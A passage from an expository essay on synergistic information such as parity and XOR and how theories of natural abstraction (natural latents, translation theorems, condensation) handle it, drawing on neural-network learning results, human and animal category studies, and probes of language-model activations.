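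The experiments used 100,000 examples. A network trained only on final answers learned nothing. Scoring the intermediate steps while letting the network build on its own earlier outputs improved those steps but not the final answer, because mistakes accumulated. Supplying the correct earlier steps solved the problem, and so did a filter that held back later steps until the earlier ones were reliable.

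Later work shows that a network can learn to do without the written steps. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), a simplified one-layer transformer first learns a hidden parity from worked steps. Training then gradually removes the steps until the network gives the answer directly. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a similar result for a transformer with log₂ k layers, where k is the number of relevant bits (five layers for 32 bits). The finished network performs a computation that it could not feasibly have learned from inputs and answers alone.

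The order of the steps matters too. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) trained transformers on 100-bit inputs with 50, 75 or 90 relevant bits. The number of examples needed hardly depended on the number of relevant bits when the steps followed the same order in every example, but grew roughly in proportion to it when the order varied.

All of this help comes from someone who knows the rule, since a worked step reveals which bits to combine. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) partly removes the need for a teacher, because the network develops its own intermediate signals instead of being given the steps. In the paper's theoretical analysis, however, the network trains first on the parity of a few bits and then adds one bit in each phase, so a teacher still has to put the lessons in the right order.

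### Six ways to sort eight objects

People's reputation for finding XOR fairly easy comes largely from *Learning and Memorization of Classifications*, a 1961 study by Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins. They used eight objects that differed in three two-valued features, such as size, colour and shape. There are six basically different ways to sort such objects into two groups of four. Participants guessed each object's group, heard whether they were right, and continued until they had learned the sorting.

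The table lists four of the six, with the best accuracy someone could reach by looking at only one or two features.

| Rule for the group | One feature | Two features | Difficulty in 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature decides | 100% | 100% | Easiest |
| XOR of two features | 50% | 100% | Second |
| At least two of three typical features | 75% | 75% | Third, level with two others |
| Parity of all three features | 50% | 50% | Hardest |

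XOR was the second easiest rule for people to learn, even though neither of its features is any use alone. The "typical features" rule was harder, though it resembles an everyday category such as birds, where most members share most of the usual traits. A learner that considered each feature separately would find it easier than XOR. But the parity of three features was the hardest to learn, and with only eight objects, people could learn it by memorising every one.

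Kenneth Kurtz and colleagues revisited the ranking in 2013, in *Human Learning of Elemental Category Structures*. Across eight experiments, XOR was easier than the typical-features rule, equally hard or harder, depending on the learning conditions. Their results support the idea that putting the rule into words plays a role in learning it. An XOR rule can be as short as "large black ones and small white ones", and someone looking for a phrase like that may find it quickly.

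Monkeys have no such phrases. In *Category Learning in Rhesus Monkeys* (2004), David Smith, John Paul Minda and David Washburn gave the tasks to rhesus monkeys. The easiest and hardest kinds of task were the same for monkeys as for people, but the monkeys found XOR very difficult. So two species that could see the same objects and features differed in how easily they learned a rule with just two relevant bits. This doesn't show that monkeys can't have the concept.

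### Same and different

The XOR of two bits is 1 when they are different, and many animals can learn to judge whether two things are the same or different. In *The Concepts of 'Sameness' and 'Difference' in an Insect* (2001), Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained honeybees to choose whichever of two colours matched one they had just seen. The bees then chose matching patterns without further training. Anthony Wright and Jeffrey Katz found that monkeys and pigeons trained on only eight pictures failed to apply the same/different rule to new ones. Both succeeded after training on hundreds of pictures, although the pigeons needed more.

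This task is much easier than XOR because real objects have many features, so these results are weaker evidence that animals are good at finding synergistic information than success at XOR would be. Suppose each object has twenty yes-or-no features, and the second object is equally likely to be a copy of the first or a fresh random one. Seeing only one of the objects gives no information about whether the second is a copy. But a learner who compares just one feature, and answers "same" whenever it matches, is right 75% of the time, and comparing more features improves on this. In the lamp problem, by contrast, finding nine of the ten switches didn't help predict the lamp at all.

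Whether sameness is a natural latent depends on how the objects are divided into parts. If the parts are the two objects, neither contains any information about whether they match. If each part contains ten features of both objects, either part almost determines whether they match, leaving 0.006 bits of uncertainty on average. Mediation also holds exactly, because once we know whether the second object is a copy, one group of ten comparisons gives no information about the other. So sameness is an approximate natural latent over these parts. It is synergistic between objects but redundant across their features, much as the parity of the row of coins was synergistic across space and redundant across time. Bees' ability to learn sameness is therefore poor evidence that they could learn parity in general.

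### XORs inside language models

Researchers can also look for XOR inside a trained network. A *linear probe* predicts a feature from a network's activations by checking whether their weighted sum exceeds a threshold. If a network represents two features linearly and independently, a probe can also read their AND or their OR, but not their XOR. The four combinations of the features are like the corners of a square, and XOR has the same value at opposite corners, so no straight line separates the two values. The best line classifies three of the four corners correctly, or 75%.

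Sam Marks tested this in 2024, in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, expecting to show that language models don't represent XORs of unrelated features. He gave LLaMA-2-13B short statements about where cities are. Some began with "Alice" and others with "Bob", and half contained the word "not". A probe could detect almost perfectly whether a statement began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both, although the model had no obvious use for that fact. After Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probe no longer beat the 75% baseline.

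Evidence from other models is mixed. In the discussion of the post, one reader tested another language model on product reviews and reported that probes identified each feature with over 90% accuracy but the features' XOR with at most 75%. Another reported that in Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, accuracy on XOR exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training. Readers also worried that the original probes had overfit, because they had 5,120 weights and only about 2,400 training statements. Marks then ran a further check with 10,000 inputs.

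Some XORs are useful to a language model. "Oslo is not in Venezuela" is true because Oslo isn't in Venezuela and the sentence contains "not". A model that computes truth has to reverse its answer when a sentence contains "not", and this reversal is an XOR. The model might then apply the same operation to other features, whether or not the result is useful.

XORs could also be a side effect. One participant suggested that a network computes each feature slightly differently when another is present, because the two compete for the same components, and a probe could pick up the difference. Another participant ran artificial features through small random networks and found that XORs became readable when the inputs contained many copies of each feature, but not when they contained one. If that applies to language models, redundancy in the original features makes their XOR easy to read.

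Marks also found that the XOR accounted for less of the variation in the model's activity than the original features did. And a probe shows only that someone can extract the information, not that the model uses it, so the finding is weak evidence that language models have concepts like "begins with Alice or contains *not*, but not both". The finding also covers only XORs of two features. A thousand features have about half a million pairwise XORs but around 10³⁰¹ XORs of any number of them, and no model could store each of those separately.

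Removing parts of a network gives better evidence about what the network uses. In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022), Proca, Rosas and colleagues trained small networks with two layers of ten neurons, either to copy one of two inputs or to compute their XOR. They measured the synergy between pairs of neurons with partial information decomposition, then removed neurons in order of synergy. In the XOR networks, removing the most synergistic neurons first reduced performance much faster than removing the least synergistic ones first. In further experiments, networks became more synergistic as they learned more tasks.

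They also trained some networks with *dropout*, which adds noise by switching off random neurons during training. Dropout increased redundancy among the neurons for both tasks. A network can therefore learn to compute a synergistic function of its inputs even as its neurons become more redundant.

### Which concepts would different learners share?

Wentworth's argument about word learning assumes that people who have seen different samples of the world arrive at similar candidate concepts. This is plausible for redundant information, whatever learning method they use. A person, a monkey and a neural network can all estimate a coin's bias from a few hundred flips, even if a tenth of the records are wrong. But whether a learner finds a large parity depends on how it learns. A learner that solves equations finds the rule if the data are clean, while one that relies on averages does not. A learner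 with a good teacher can find it whether or not the data are clean.

People share at least one parity concept, that of an even number. But children learn it at school by pairing objects with a teacher's help, and never have to work out which objects to count. People agree on such a concept more because they were taught it than because each of them discovered it separately.

A harder problem for the claim of convergence is that a natural latent can exist without any practical way to find it. For example, a string of 100 bits might have even parity on a hidden set of 50, with 25 in each half of the string. As with any parity-constrained string cut in two, the parity of the hidden bits in either half is an exact natural latent, but a learner that relies on averages would need an astronomical number of questions to find it. A learner could instead find the hidden bits by solving equations, but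 if the constraint fails 10% of the time, the latent is only approximate and this method becomes impractical as the strings get longer.

The translation theorem doesn't help here, because it requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions. If Alice knows the hidden set and Bob doesn't, Bob treats the halves as independent, so his predictions differ from hers. The condition that makes a concept translatable therefore doesn't ensure that different minds will learn it. Learners also need a practical way to find the concept in their data, and redundancy provides one only when they can recognise the shared information in each part without already knowing how to read it.

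## Is missing such structure a flaw or a feature?

If two people can't count on sharing a concept like parity, a theory of shared concepts may be right to leave it out. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem and a calculation about missing information each provide an argument for this view. The argument against it is that people's concepts of dogs, machines and computer programs seem to depend on how the parts are arranged.

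### Guaranteed translation

In the translation theorem, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Bob's latent M determines Alice's latent R if M satisfies mediation and Alice can compute R from either part alone.

The exact case has a short proof. Given M, the two parts are independent, so what Alice computes from X₁ is independent of what she computes from X₂. But both computations give R, and a variable is independent of itself only if it doesn't vary. In symbols,

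H(R|M) = I(R;R|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) = 0.

Wentworth and Lorell use diagrams instead, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* offers an algebraic alternative.

If the conditions hold only approximately, M leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about R. For the median of a thousand coin flips, ε_med is 0 and ε_red is 0.058 bits, so knowing the coin's bias leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. For the parity of the flips, ε_red is almost 1 bit, so the limit is almost 2 bits. This limit is uninformative because parity is a one-bit variable and can't have more than 1 bit of uncertainty.

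Suppose Alice's latent is the parity bit of ten independent coins. Bob needs no latent, because the coins are independent. A constant satisfies mediation, and the parity bit can't be worked out from a constant. Bob can predict the coins as well as anyone without ever having thought of parity. If good abstractions are the ones that every competent predictor is sure to have, the parity bit isn't one of them, and a theory that omits it is working correctly.

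The argument doesn't carry over to a parity constraint. With two parts, Bob could use all of X₁ or all of X₂ as a latent, which is why Alice must be able to compute hers from either. With ten parts, a single part generally doesn't mediate, but any nine together do. Alice must therefore be able to compute her latent from any nine of the ten, which is only weak redundancy.

Weak redundancy and mediation are also enough for exact translation. Given Bob's latent, the parts vary independently, so changing them one at a time can turn any possible configuration into any other. No single change can affect Alice's latent, because the other nine parts determine it. Alice's latent must therefore be the same for every configuration that is possible given Bob's latent.

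For ten bits under a parity constraint, the whole string meets both conditions, so any latent that explains the dependence among the bits determines the string. Alice and Bob don't need to translate the constraint itself, because they make the same predictions and both already know that odd strings never occur. So requiring translation explains why a theory can omit the parity of independent coins, but it doesn't justify strong redundancy for systems of three or more parts.

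The guarantee also sets a very high standard. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's paper pointed out that half of the proof depends on covering every possible Bob, including one whose only latent is all of X₁. This Bob's only notion of a coin's bias would be a complete list of the first batch of flips. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this by claiming that, "absent further constraints", only natural latents have the guarantee. If every Bob Alice is likely to meet can count, she can safely expect more than the theorem guarantees.

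The theorem's guarantee may also be of little use in practice. Erik and colleagues object that information theory ignores how hard a computation is. Their example is a *one-way permutation*, a way of scrambling data that is easy to carry out but practically impossible to undo. The scrambled data contain all the information in the original, but someone with only the scrambled version can't use it. Bob's latent could likewise determine Alice's without Bob being able to work hers out. By contrast, Alice can teach Bob the parity of ten coins in one sentence, by telling him to count the heads and see whether the number is even. The theorem covers what follows from Bob's latent alone, not what he could compute from the coins after an explanation.

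Wentworth and Lorell also suggest why minds might settle on natural latents even without communicating. A mind with little memory should tend to keep the smallest mediator, and a mind that must cope with losing any single input should track redundant information. Neither reason favors tracking the parity of independent coins.

### Fifty missing inputs

In *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*, Wentworth calculates how well an observer can predict the output of a random yes-or-no function of a million bits when 50 of those bits are unknown. The observer knows the whole function, whose output for each possible input was set by a fair coin flip.

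The 50 unknown bits have 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵, and each leads to an output that came from a separate coin flip. With so many flips, the share of ones is almost exactly half, and typically misses it by about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. On average, everything the observer knows gives

2⁻⁵⁰ / (2 ln 2) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ bits

of information about the output. Each further unknown bit halves this figure.

Almost all functions of a million bits behave like this. Wentworth infers that usable concepts must come from the rare exceptions, and suggests that voting functions may be the least sensitive. These functions add up weighted inputs and check whether the total is positive. The table shows how often an observer could guess the output correctly. The vote has one extra input to avoid ties.

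| Unknown inputs | Random function | Parity | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 99.96% |
| 10 | 51% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 50.000001% | 50% | 99.8% |

Parity is even more sensitive than a random function, since a single unknown input makes it unpredictable. Wentworth adds that even a superintelligence would measure a gas with limited precision, so it would make the same predictions as a human physicist, based on quantities like energy.

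But with no unknown inputs, all three functions are equally predictable, and many systems are small or accessible enough for someone to read every input. People who publish large files often also publish a *checksum*, a short string that a program computes from every bit of the file. If a single bit changes during a download, about half the bits of a typical modern checksum change, so the user can tell that the copy is faulty. A majority vote over the same bits would almost never change, so it would almost always miss the error. A computer can read a million bits in a fraction of a second, so having to read every bit is a trivial drawback here.

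Sensitive functions can also have very few inputs. Many staircases have a light switch at the top and another at the bottom, and flipping either one changes the light. Whether the light is on therefore depends on whether the switches are in the same position. Someone who sees only one switch can't tell whether the light is on, but the concept is easy to understand.

Wentworth's calculation shows that sensitive concepts are hard to use because they require a complete reading of their inputs, and an error in any one input does as much harm as not knowing it. Nobody can get such a reading of a gas, but the calculation doesn't show that these concepts are useless when someone can get one.

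### No evidence or weak evidence?

In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, Thane Ruthenis argues that the theory misses concepts people clearly have. No single atom shows that an animal is a dog. If a nanomachine built atom by atom is either travelling or extracting resources, the exact position of its twelfth appendage might be consistent with both. What a computer program does depends on having all its operations in the right places, and two programs that do the same thing may use different algorithms and languages. When a commenter suggested that the theory could ignore synergistic information, Ruthenis replied that such information seems "a pretty major feature of reality".

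Wentworth's reply about the dog was that strong redundancy is too strict and weak redundancy too lenient, but the intermediate condition based on 2% of the atoms has the problem of secret sharing. Whether the theory needs a new condition depends on whether these examples involve synergy.

An appendage's position can be consistent with two tasks without being equally likely under both. A coin flip that lands heads is consistent with almost any bias, but it is still evidence about the bias. Suppose the nanomachine has eleven arms, each either up or down, and two equally likely tasks, travelling and extracting resources. In one design, each arm is in the position that suits the task 70% of the time, independently of the others. In another, the machine travels when an even number of arms are up and extracts resources otherwise, with every combination for a given task equally likely. In both designs,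 either position of a single arm is consistent with either task. The table gives the information about the task in bits.

| Design | One arm | Ten arms | All eleven arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each arm suits the task 70% of the time | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Parity of the arms sets the task | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the 70% design the evidence accumulates, and weak redundancy nearly holds, because leaving out one arm loses only 0.03 bits. Larger chunks would also bring this design closer to strong redundancy, as they do for the rolls of a die. Only the parity design is synergistic in the sense that matters here. It isn't clear from Ruthenis's description which design the nanomachine has.

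The dog example is mostly a case of weak evidence. Ruthenis concedes that small pieces of a scene carry a little information about the animal. In a fixed block of space divided into tiny cubes, those near the edge are more likely to contain air if the animal is a dog than if it is an elephant. If each edge cube contains flesh 51% of the time for elephants and 49% for dogs, one cube gives 0.0003 bits, but a count over 10,000 independent cubes identifies the animal 98% of the time. Telling a dog from a cat is harder, but Ruthenis notes that a head, a paw or a strand of DNA would be enough. "Dog" is therefore not synergistic information over all the atoms, since a small, well-chosen group of them reveals it.

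Ruthenis also argues that even a dog's head is not enough, because the object might be a statue or an engineered mixture of species. On this view, someone can infer the same thing from the head, the DNA or the bark only if they already know that the object is an ordinary animal. That knowledge makes the features depend on one another, much as the announcement did for the two hidden coins. This would be right if every conceivable combination of features were equally common. But people learn from the objects they actually meet, and almost everything that barks and wags its tail has a dog's DNA, so the features are strongly correlated even before anyone knows whether the object is an ordinary animal.

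Another of Ruthenis's examples is a picture of 100 by 100 squares in which eight adjacent squares are black and the rest white. The shape of the black patch is supposed to be synergistic, because it gives almost no information about which particular squares are black. In the simplest version, the eight squares form either a row or a column, placed at random and allowed to wrap around the edges. No single square gives any information about which it is. But two squares side by side can both be black only if the patch is a row, and one quarter of the picture gives about 0.28 bits on average, whereas under a parity rule it would give none. The shape depends on several squares at once, but only on neighbouring ones, and moderately sized chunks often reveal it.

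Programs are a better case for Ruthenis. Many sorting programs repeatedly compare two neighbouring items, a and then b, and swap them if they are in the wrong order. "Swap if a > b" puts a list in increasing order, and so does "swap if b < a". Reversing only the sign or exchanging only the letters gives decreasing order, while doing both keeps the order increasing. The direction is thus the XOR of two features of one short line, the sign and the order of the letters. If programmers wrote all four versions equally often, neither feature alone would give any information about the direction.

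Larger cases are easy to build, such as a chain of a thousand gates that each pass a bit on or reverse it. The output depends on whether the number of reversing gates is even. Still, a program's general purpose is often redundant in its text, even though its exact behaviour can depend on every character. A person can usually tell from a fragment that a program sorts things, because programmers reuse familiar pieces and choose helpful names.

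### When a mechanism reads the arrangement

The sorting program's direction is easy to see from its output. If it sorts a thousand different numbers, any two entries and their positions are enough to tell whether the order is increasing or decreasing. If it sorts several unrelated lists, each output determines the direction, and once the direction is known, one output gives no information about another. The direction is then an exact natural latent over the outputs, even though in the program's text it is the XOR of two features.

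This suggests how the two sides might be reconciled. A mechanism that responds to a joint configuration turns it into a single variable, which ordinary processes can then copy to many places. *A Synergistic Perspective on Multivariate Computation and Causality in Complex Systems* (2024) describes the first step. It treats a system as computing when its state depends on several inputs together, and measures this as synergy. It also connects such computation to what statisticians call a *collider*, a variable with more than one cause. For the second step, Erik and colleagues explain in their summary of the theory that information travelling a long way without loss is redundant, because every layer it passes through contains it.

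A key with five cuts, each at one of six depths, can have 7,776 shapes, and a door lock turns only if all five cuts are right. A single wrong cut is enough to show that the key won't work, so the relation is not pure parity. But someone who has found four correct cuts on a random key should still expect it to fail five times in six. Once the door opens, a person inside hears it, a camera in the hall records it and the room gets colder. Any of these is enough to learn that the door opened, without examining the key.

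Living cells provide an example closer to parity. A cell reads a gene in groups of three letters. One or two extra letters shift the grouping of everything after them, but a third restores it. The grouping after the last change therefore depends on the number of extra letters minus the number of missing ones, modulo 3. If each of several sites were equally likely to have an extra letter, a missing letter or no change, knowing all the sites but one would give no information about the final grouping. In 1961, Francis Crick, Sydney Brenner and colleagues combined three such changes in a virus and found that its gene worked again, which they used as evidence that cells read genes in threes. Cells make many copies of a protein from one gene, so the grouping affects all of them.

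The same idea bears on the objection that the theory depends on the choice of variables. A reply in *Results don’t discuss encoding/representation of abstractions* argues that it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of several distant patches of space and time, since an observer's senses don't generally mix them by default. The parity of ten coins in ten rooms is such a mixture. But a lock, a cell or a person who walks through the rooms and counts can combine states from several places and leave the result in one place. The result is then an ordinary local variable that the theory can handle.

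This also helps to explain which synergistic facts people have concepts for. A hundred bits have about 10³⁰ parities, and almost none of them will ever affect anything else. People care about the few that some mechanism reads, such as a computer's check bit or the state of a staircase light.

A disagreement about squirrels fits the same pattern. *Specialization is a driver of natural ontology* suggests that a squirrel is a good object partly because its parts share roughly the same genome. A commenter objected that the genome hardly matters to anyone who isn't doing biology, and that a squirrel whose legs belonged to another species would still seem like one animal if it foraged and moved as one. The genome is redundant, since almost every cell has a copy, but most people form their concept of a squirrel from its body and behaviour, which depend on how its cells express the genome.

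### Before the door opens, and if it never does

A result becomes redundant only after a mechanism has produced it. But someone choosing between keys needs to know which one will work before trying them, and a programmer wants to find a reversed comparison before running the program. Both have to examine how the parts are arranged. A theory that identifies only the result, after it has occurred, provides a useful concept but not the one needed to predict it.

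The copies may also contain much less information than the original. The open door shows that the key fits, which is one yes-or-no answer. It doesn't show the depths of the key's five cuts, which a locksmith needs to make a duplicate. Those depths amount to 12.9 bits if every shape is equally likely.

Some arrangements never get read. Suppose half the keys in a drawer fit a door, and people try one key in a hundred. For each key, the traces around the door show whether it opened the door, failed, or was never tried. That result is redundant across the traces, but on average it gives only 0.01 bits about whether the key fits, because an untried key leaves the same traces whether or not it fits.

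People say that an unused key fits a lock, meaning that it *would* open the door. They can test this without turning the key by comparing its cuts with the lock's pins one at a time, and each match is some evidence that the key fits. A secret that has been XOR-shared between two safes cannot be checked piece by piece like this, because each safe on its own contains only random digits. If nobody ever combines the digits, the secret may not be recorded anywhere else. Yet the owner can truthfully say that the safes hold the secret, because anyone who opened both could read it.

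## How could a theory of abstraction take synergy into account?

Ruthenis proposed a repair along with the objection. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* starts with a method that uses only redundancy, then adds synergistic variables to its inputs.

The redundancy method sorts shared information into layers. Suppose a shop sells six products, of which five are toys. Three of the toys are cars and three are construction sets, with a LEGO car counted as both. For every group of products, the method extracts the information that all the members share. It then removes from each group any information that a larger group already covers, and deletes the groups with nothing left. "Product" ends up at the top and "toy" below it, with "car" and "construction set" side by side on the next layer and the details of each product at the bottom. The description is short because each shared fact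 appears only once.

A redundancy test detects nothing shared among three bits related by parity, because every pair is independent. Ruthenis therefore defines a *synergistic variable* s for every set of parts, the variable that gives the most information about the whole set while being independent of every smaller subset. For two fair coins, s is their XOR. Unlike partial information decomposition, this definition needs no separate target variable. The full procedure is to add the synergistic variables of all subsets to the original variables, then look for redundancy in the enlarged set.

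Under a parity constraint on three bits, the XOR of any two bits equals the third. The pool therefore contains each bit twice, once as itself and once as the synergistic variable of the other two, and the redundancy step finds three shared bits. With ten bits, the parity of any subset equals the parity of the remaining bits, so the procedure returns 511 shared bits, one for each way of dividing the string in two. These are the same 511 latents that different choices of two chunks gave earlier, but here nobody has to choose the chunks. The procedure also distinguishes the parity constraint from ten independent coins, for which no two subsets have related parities and the redundancy step finds nothing.

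### Dogs and Shamir's shares

Ruthenis uses the two steps to explain concepts that seem both synergistic and redundant. In this account, a dog's skull, bark and DNA are each synergistic over their own pieces, and "dog" is what these features have in common. Ruthenis claims more generally that every natural latent is a function of the synergistic variables over the pieces of each part.

The argument for the general claim is that a concept's examples will end up including only the pieces that the concept needs. If some examples of dogs included the rocks lying near them and others included grass, "dog" would no longer account for everything that the examples share. But a piece can be necessary without being synergistic. In the nanomachine whose arms each suit its task 70% of the time, every arm adds to the evidence and is also evidence by itself. Ruthenis allows for this possibility but rejects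 it mainly on intuition, so the general claim is still a conjecture.

Shamir's shares raise a different problem, because the definition of a synergistic variable doesn't single out the secret. In the example modulo 11, the secret is independent of each share and carries 3.46 bits, the most that a synergistic variable over two shares can carry. The slope of the line also meets both conditions, as do the values at x = 5 to x = 10, which the dealer never handed out, so every pair of shares has eight equally good candidates. Ruthenis argues that the redundancy step will bundle all large enough groups of shares together because they have the same synergistic variable, the secret. But if the procedure chose the secret for one pair and the slope for another, the redundancy step would have no shared variable by which to bundle those pairs.

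The problem doesn't arise for independent fair bits, because their parity is the only candidate. For larger variables, the definition must either include a rule for choosing among the candidates or keep them all, which amounts to keeping the entire line.

### More bits than the system contains

Ruthenis set out to find the shortest description of a system, but the repair makes the description longer. Two coins have 2 bits of entropy, and adding their XOR brings the description to 3 bits. Ten independent coins have 10 bits of entropy but 1,023 subset parities, counting the coins themselves. No two of these parities share any information, so the redundancy step can't remove any of them, and the description grows to 1,023 bits.

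Partial information decomposition avoids this kind of growth because its parts are numbers, which one can subtract from a total. But Ruthenis wants variables, which could serve as concepts, and one cannot subtract one variable's entropy from another's when the two are independent.

A tentative answer in the same essay is to treat a system's rule as a variable too. Suppose a factory has two kinds of machine, one that prints only even ten-bit strings and one that prints only odd ones. A string from an unknown machine has 10 bits of entropy. Parity, which identifies the kind of machine, accounts for 1 bit, and the rest of the string accounts for 9. Parity is also an exact natural latent over several strings from the same machine, because any one string reveals it and the strings are otherwise independent. This seems right for anyone who meets both kinds of machine. If every machine prints even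 strings, however, the rule never varies and has no entropy, so the strings again have 511 parities but only 9 bits of entropy. Ruthenis warns that the idea "may be fundamentally confused".

The search is also enormous. Five variables have 31 non-empty subsets, so the pool has up to 31 members, which form about 2.1 billion groups to check for redundancy. Ten variables give a pool of up to 1,023 members, which form about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ groups. Ruthenis accepts that any practical version would need heuristics for choosing which groups to try, but parity provides very little information to guide them.

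### Choosing which subsets must agree

A commenter on the essay suggested changing the definition of redundancy instead of treating synergy separately. Under this definition, one chooses a collection of subsets of the parts, and each subset must determine the latent. Strict redundancy results when the collection consists of all the single parts, and an exact form of weak redundancy results when it consists of all the sets that leave out one part. For a dog, the collection would contain every group of atoms that is enough to recognise it, such as those in the head or in a strand of DNA.

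For three bits under a parity constraint, one such collection consists of bit 1 alone and bits 2 and 3 together. Each chunk determines bit 1, and the two chunks are independent given bit 1, so bit 1 is an exact natural latent over them. For Shamir's shares, the collection of all threshold-sized groups gives the polynomial as the latent. The definition doesn't count anything twice, because it adds no new variables to the description.

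But the definition leaves open which collection to use. The parity of ten independent coins is redundant over the collection whose only member is the full set of ten, and any function of any system is redundant over the full set of its parts. One would have to prefer collections with many small subsets, and there is no obvious way to weigh having more subsets against having smaller ones. The number of collections also grows very quickly with the number of parts. Excluding those in which one subset contains another, there are 7.8 million for six parts and about 3 × 10⁴¹ for nine.

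Ruthenis replied with a version that narrows the choice. It looks for ways to group the variables into chunks so that the chunks have a natural latent, and keeps a latent over coarse chunks only if it contains something that the latents over finer chunks don't. The synergistic information is then essentially what the coarse latents add. Ruthenis thought this definition felt more correct than the original. It would keep Shamir's polynomial, which appears only once the chunks reach the threshold size. But for a long parity constraint, it would still return a different latent for every way of cutting the string in two.

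This approach uses the same collections that label the parts of a partial information decomposition. Wentworth considered that framework and set it aside. Erik and colleagues report that Wentworth is interested in systems with very many parts, while the decomposition deals with small ones, for which Wentworth doesn't expect any measure of redundancy to have the right properties. Later impossibility results support this pessimism about small systems, but they don't show that large systems avoid the problem. If three bits obey a parity constraint and each has a million copies, the system has three million parts. Adding up the information in the three repeated bits still gives 3 bits, although the whole system has only 2 bits of entropy.

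### Filing information by what it helps to reconstruct

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) organises latents by their use. Abram Demski's essay *Condensation* (2025) explains it with the analogy of an information desk. Visitors ask about one or more variables, and a clerk answers from a set of notebooks, which are the latents. Each notebook is tagged with the variables it helps to reconstruct, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any variable in the query. A notebook on differential equations, for example, might be tagged with both fluid mechanics and population dynamics.

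The *score* for a query is the amount of information in the notebooks that the clerk fetches. If one notebook's tags are a subset of another's, the clerk fetches the second whenever he fetches the first, so the score counts only the information that the first adds. The score is never less than the joint entropy of the variables in the query. A filing system is a *perfect condensation* if its score equals this joint entropy for every query. For three copies of a bit, a single notebook with all three tags is a perfect condensation, because every query has a score of 1 bit.

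Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same variables correspond to each other, and that this correspondence weakens gradually as the scores get worse. The result resembles Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem but applies to a whole system of concepts. Condensation also includes notebooks with a single tag, for details that belong to only one variable.

No perfect condensation exists for three bits under a parity constraint. The clerk should read 2 bits in total to answer a query about all three bits, and also 2 to answer a query about any two, so any notebook that serves only one bit must be empty. A query about bit 1 should require reading only 1 bit, so the notebook that serves only bits 2 and 3 must hold the other bit. By the same argument, every pair of bits has its own 1-bit notebook. These notebooks hold 3 bits in total, so the notebook for all three bits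 would have to contain −1 bit to make the total 2.

This impossible entry is the *interaction information*, the information that two variables share minus what they share once a third is known. For the parity bits it is 0 − 1 = −1 bit. Demski attributes the fact that perfect condensation sometimes cannot be achieved, even approximately, to negative interaction information.

The best available systems each read more bits than necessary for one query. One system keeps each bit in a separate notebook. Another keeps bit 1 in a notebook used for bits 1 and 3, and bit 2 in a notebook used for bits 2 and 3, and computes bit 3 as the XOR of the two notebooks. The table shows how many bits each system reads for each query.

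| Query | Minimum | Three separate notebooks | Two shared notebooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 1 or bit 2 alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bit 3 alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Any two bits | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All three bits | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Both systems make visitors read 1 bit more than necessary on one of the seven possible queries, and no other system has a smaller total excess across all seven. The version with shared notebooks comes in three forms, since any of the three bits can be the one that requires reading an extra bit, so four systems tie. Which is better depends on how often visitors ask each question, which wouldn't matter if a perfect condensation existed. Sharing is better if they usually want all three bits, and separate notebooks are better if they usually want one. Demski also suggests adding a penalty for storage, which would favour sharing because it stores 2 bits instead of 3.

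Even then, two people may not agree on the parts. Suppose Alice makes bit 3 the expensive one and Bob makes it bit 1. Each has a notebook used for bits 1 and 3, but Alice's contains bit 1 and Bob's contains bit 3, which are independent. Each person's pair of notebooks determines the whole string, so Alice and Bob can translate one pair into the other, but they can't translate the notebooks one for one.

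### When can the exceptions be ignored?

The commenter who wanted Ruthenis to ignore synergistic information cited condensation as a precedent, arguing that synergy only makes condensation's results more approximate. Ruthenis doubted that this would be productive. We can use the score to judge the disagreement because it quantifies the penalty for ignoring the structure.

When a single long parity constraint links the bits, storing them separately adds very little excess. If ten bits have separate notebooks, only the query about all ten requires reading more than necessary, 10 bits instead of 9. The alternative is nine notebooks that each serve bit 10 and one of the other bits. A query about bit 10 alone then requires reading 9 bits, and the total excess over all 1,023 queries is 1,793 bits. Condensation therefore stores the ten bits as if they were unrelated.

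Shamir's scheme is a much larger exception. With a million shares and a threshold of 20,000, separate notebooks for the shares hold 19.9 million bits, although the shares have a joint entropy of only 0.4 million. Storing the polynomial in one shared notebook fixes this, but then a question about a single 20-bit share also requires 0.4 million bits. The commenter is therefore right about an isolated parity constraint, but where many constraints overlap, calling the result approximate hides an error that can be fifty times the size of the true answer.

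*Research directions in condensation* (2026) replaces perfection with a condition better suited to such cases. In an *almost perfect condensation*, any sufficiently large sample of the variables that a latent serves must nearly determine it, given the latents with broader tags. The essay gives the example of a set of dice with unknown biases, where each observation is the sum of two rolls from different dice. A single observation doesn't reveal a die's bias, but enough observations involving that die do. Shamir's polynomial meets the condition if the required sample size is at least the threshold. Under a parity constraint, only samples that leave out at most one bit are large enough, and the latent they determine is the entire string, as with weak redundancy.

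The essay acknowledges that almost perfect condensation has no clear relation to the score. For example, the polynomial passes the sampling test, but its score for a query about one share is 20,000 times the minimum.

A weaker form of agreement may be enough, however. *Research directions in condensation* gives the example of a random walk, a path that goes up or down by one at each step. Two people summarise it by recording its height at a few chosen times and then filling in more times between them. If they choose different times, their records don't match one for one, but a few of one person's records nearly determine any given record of the other's. The essay suggests that such relations may still be unique enough to be interesting. The same is true of Alice and Bob's parity bits, since any notebook of Alice's is a function of Bob's two. This is less helpful for longer strings, where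 working out one bit can require all the others.

### Theories that start from synergy

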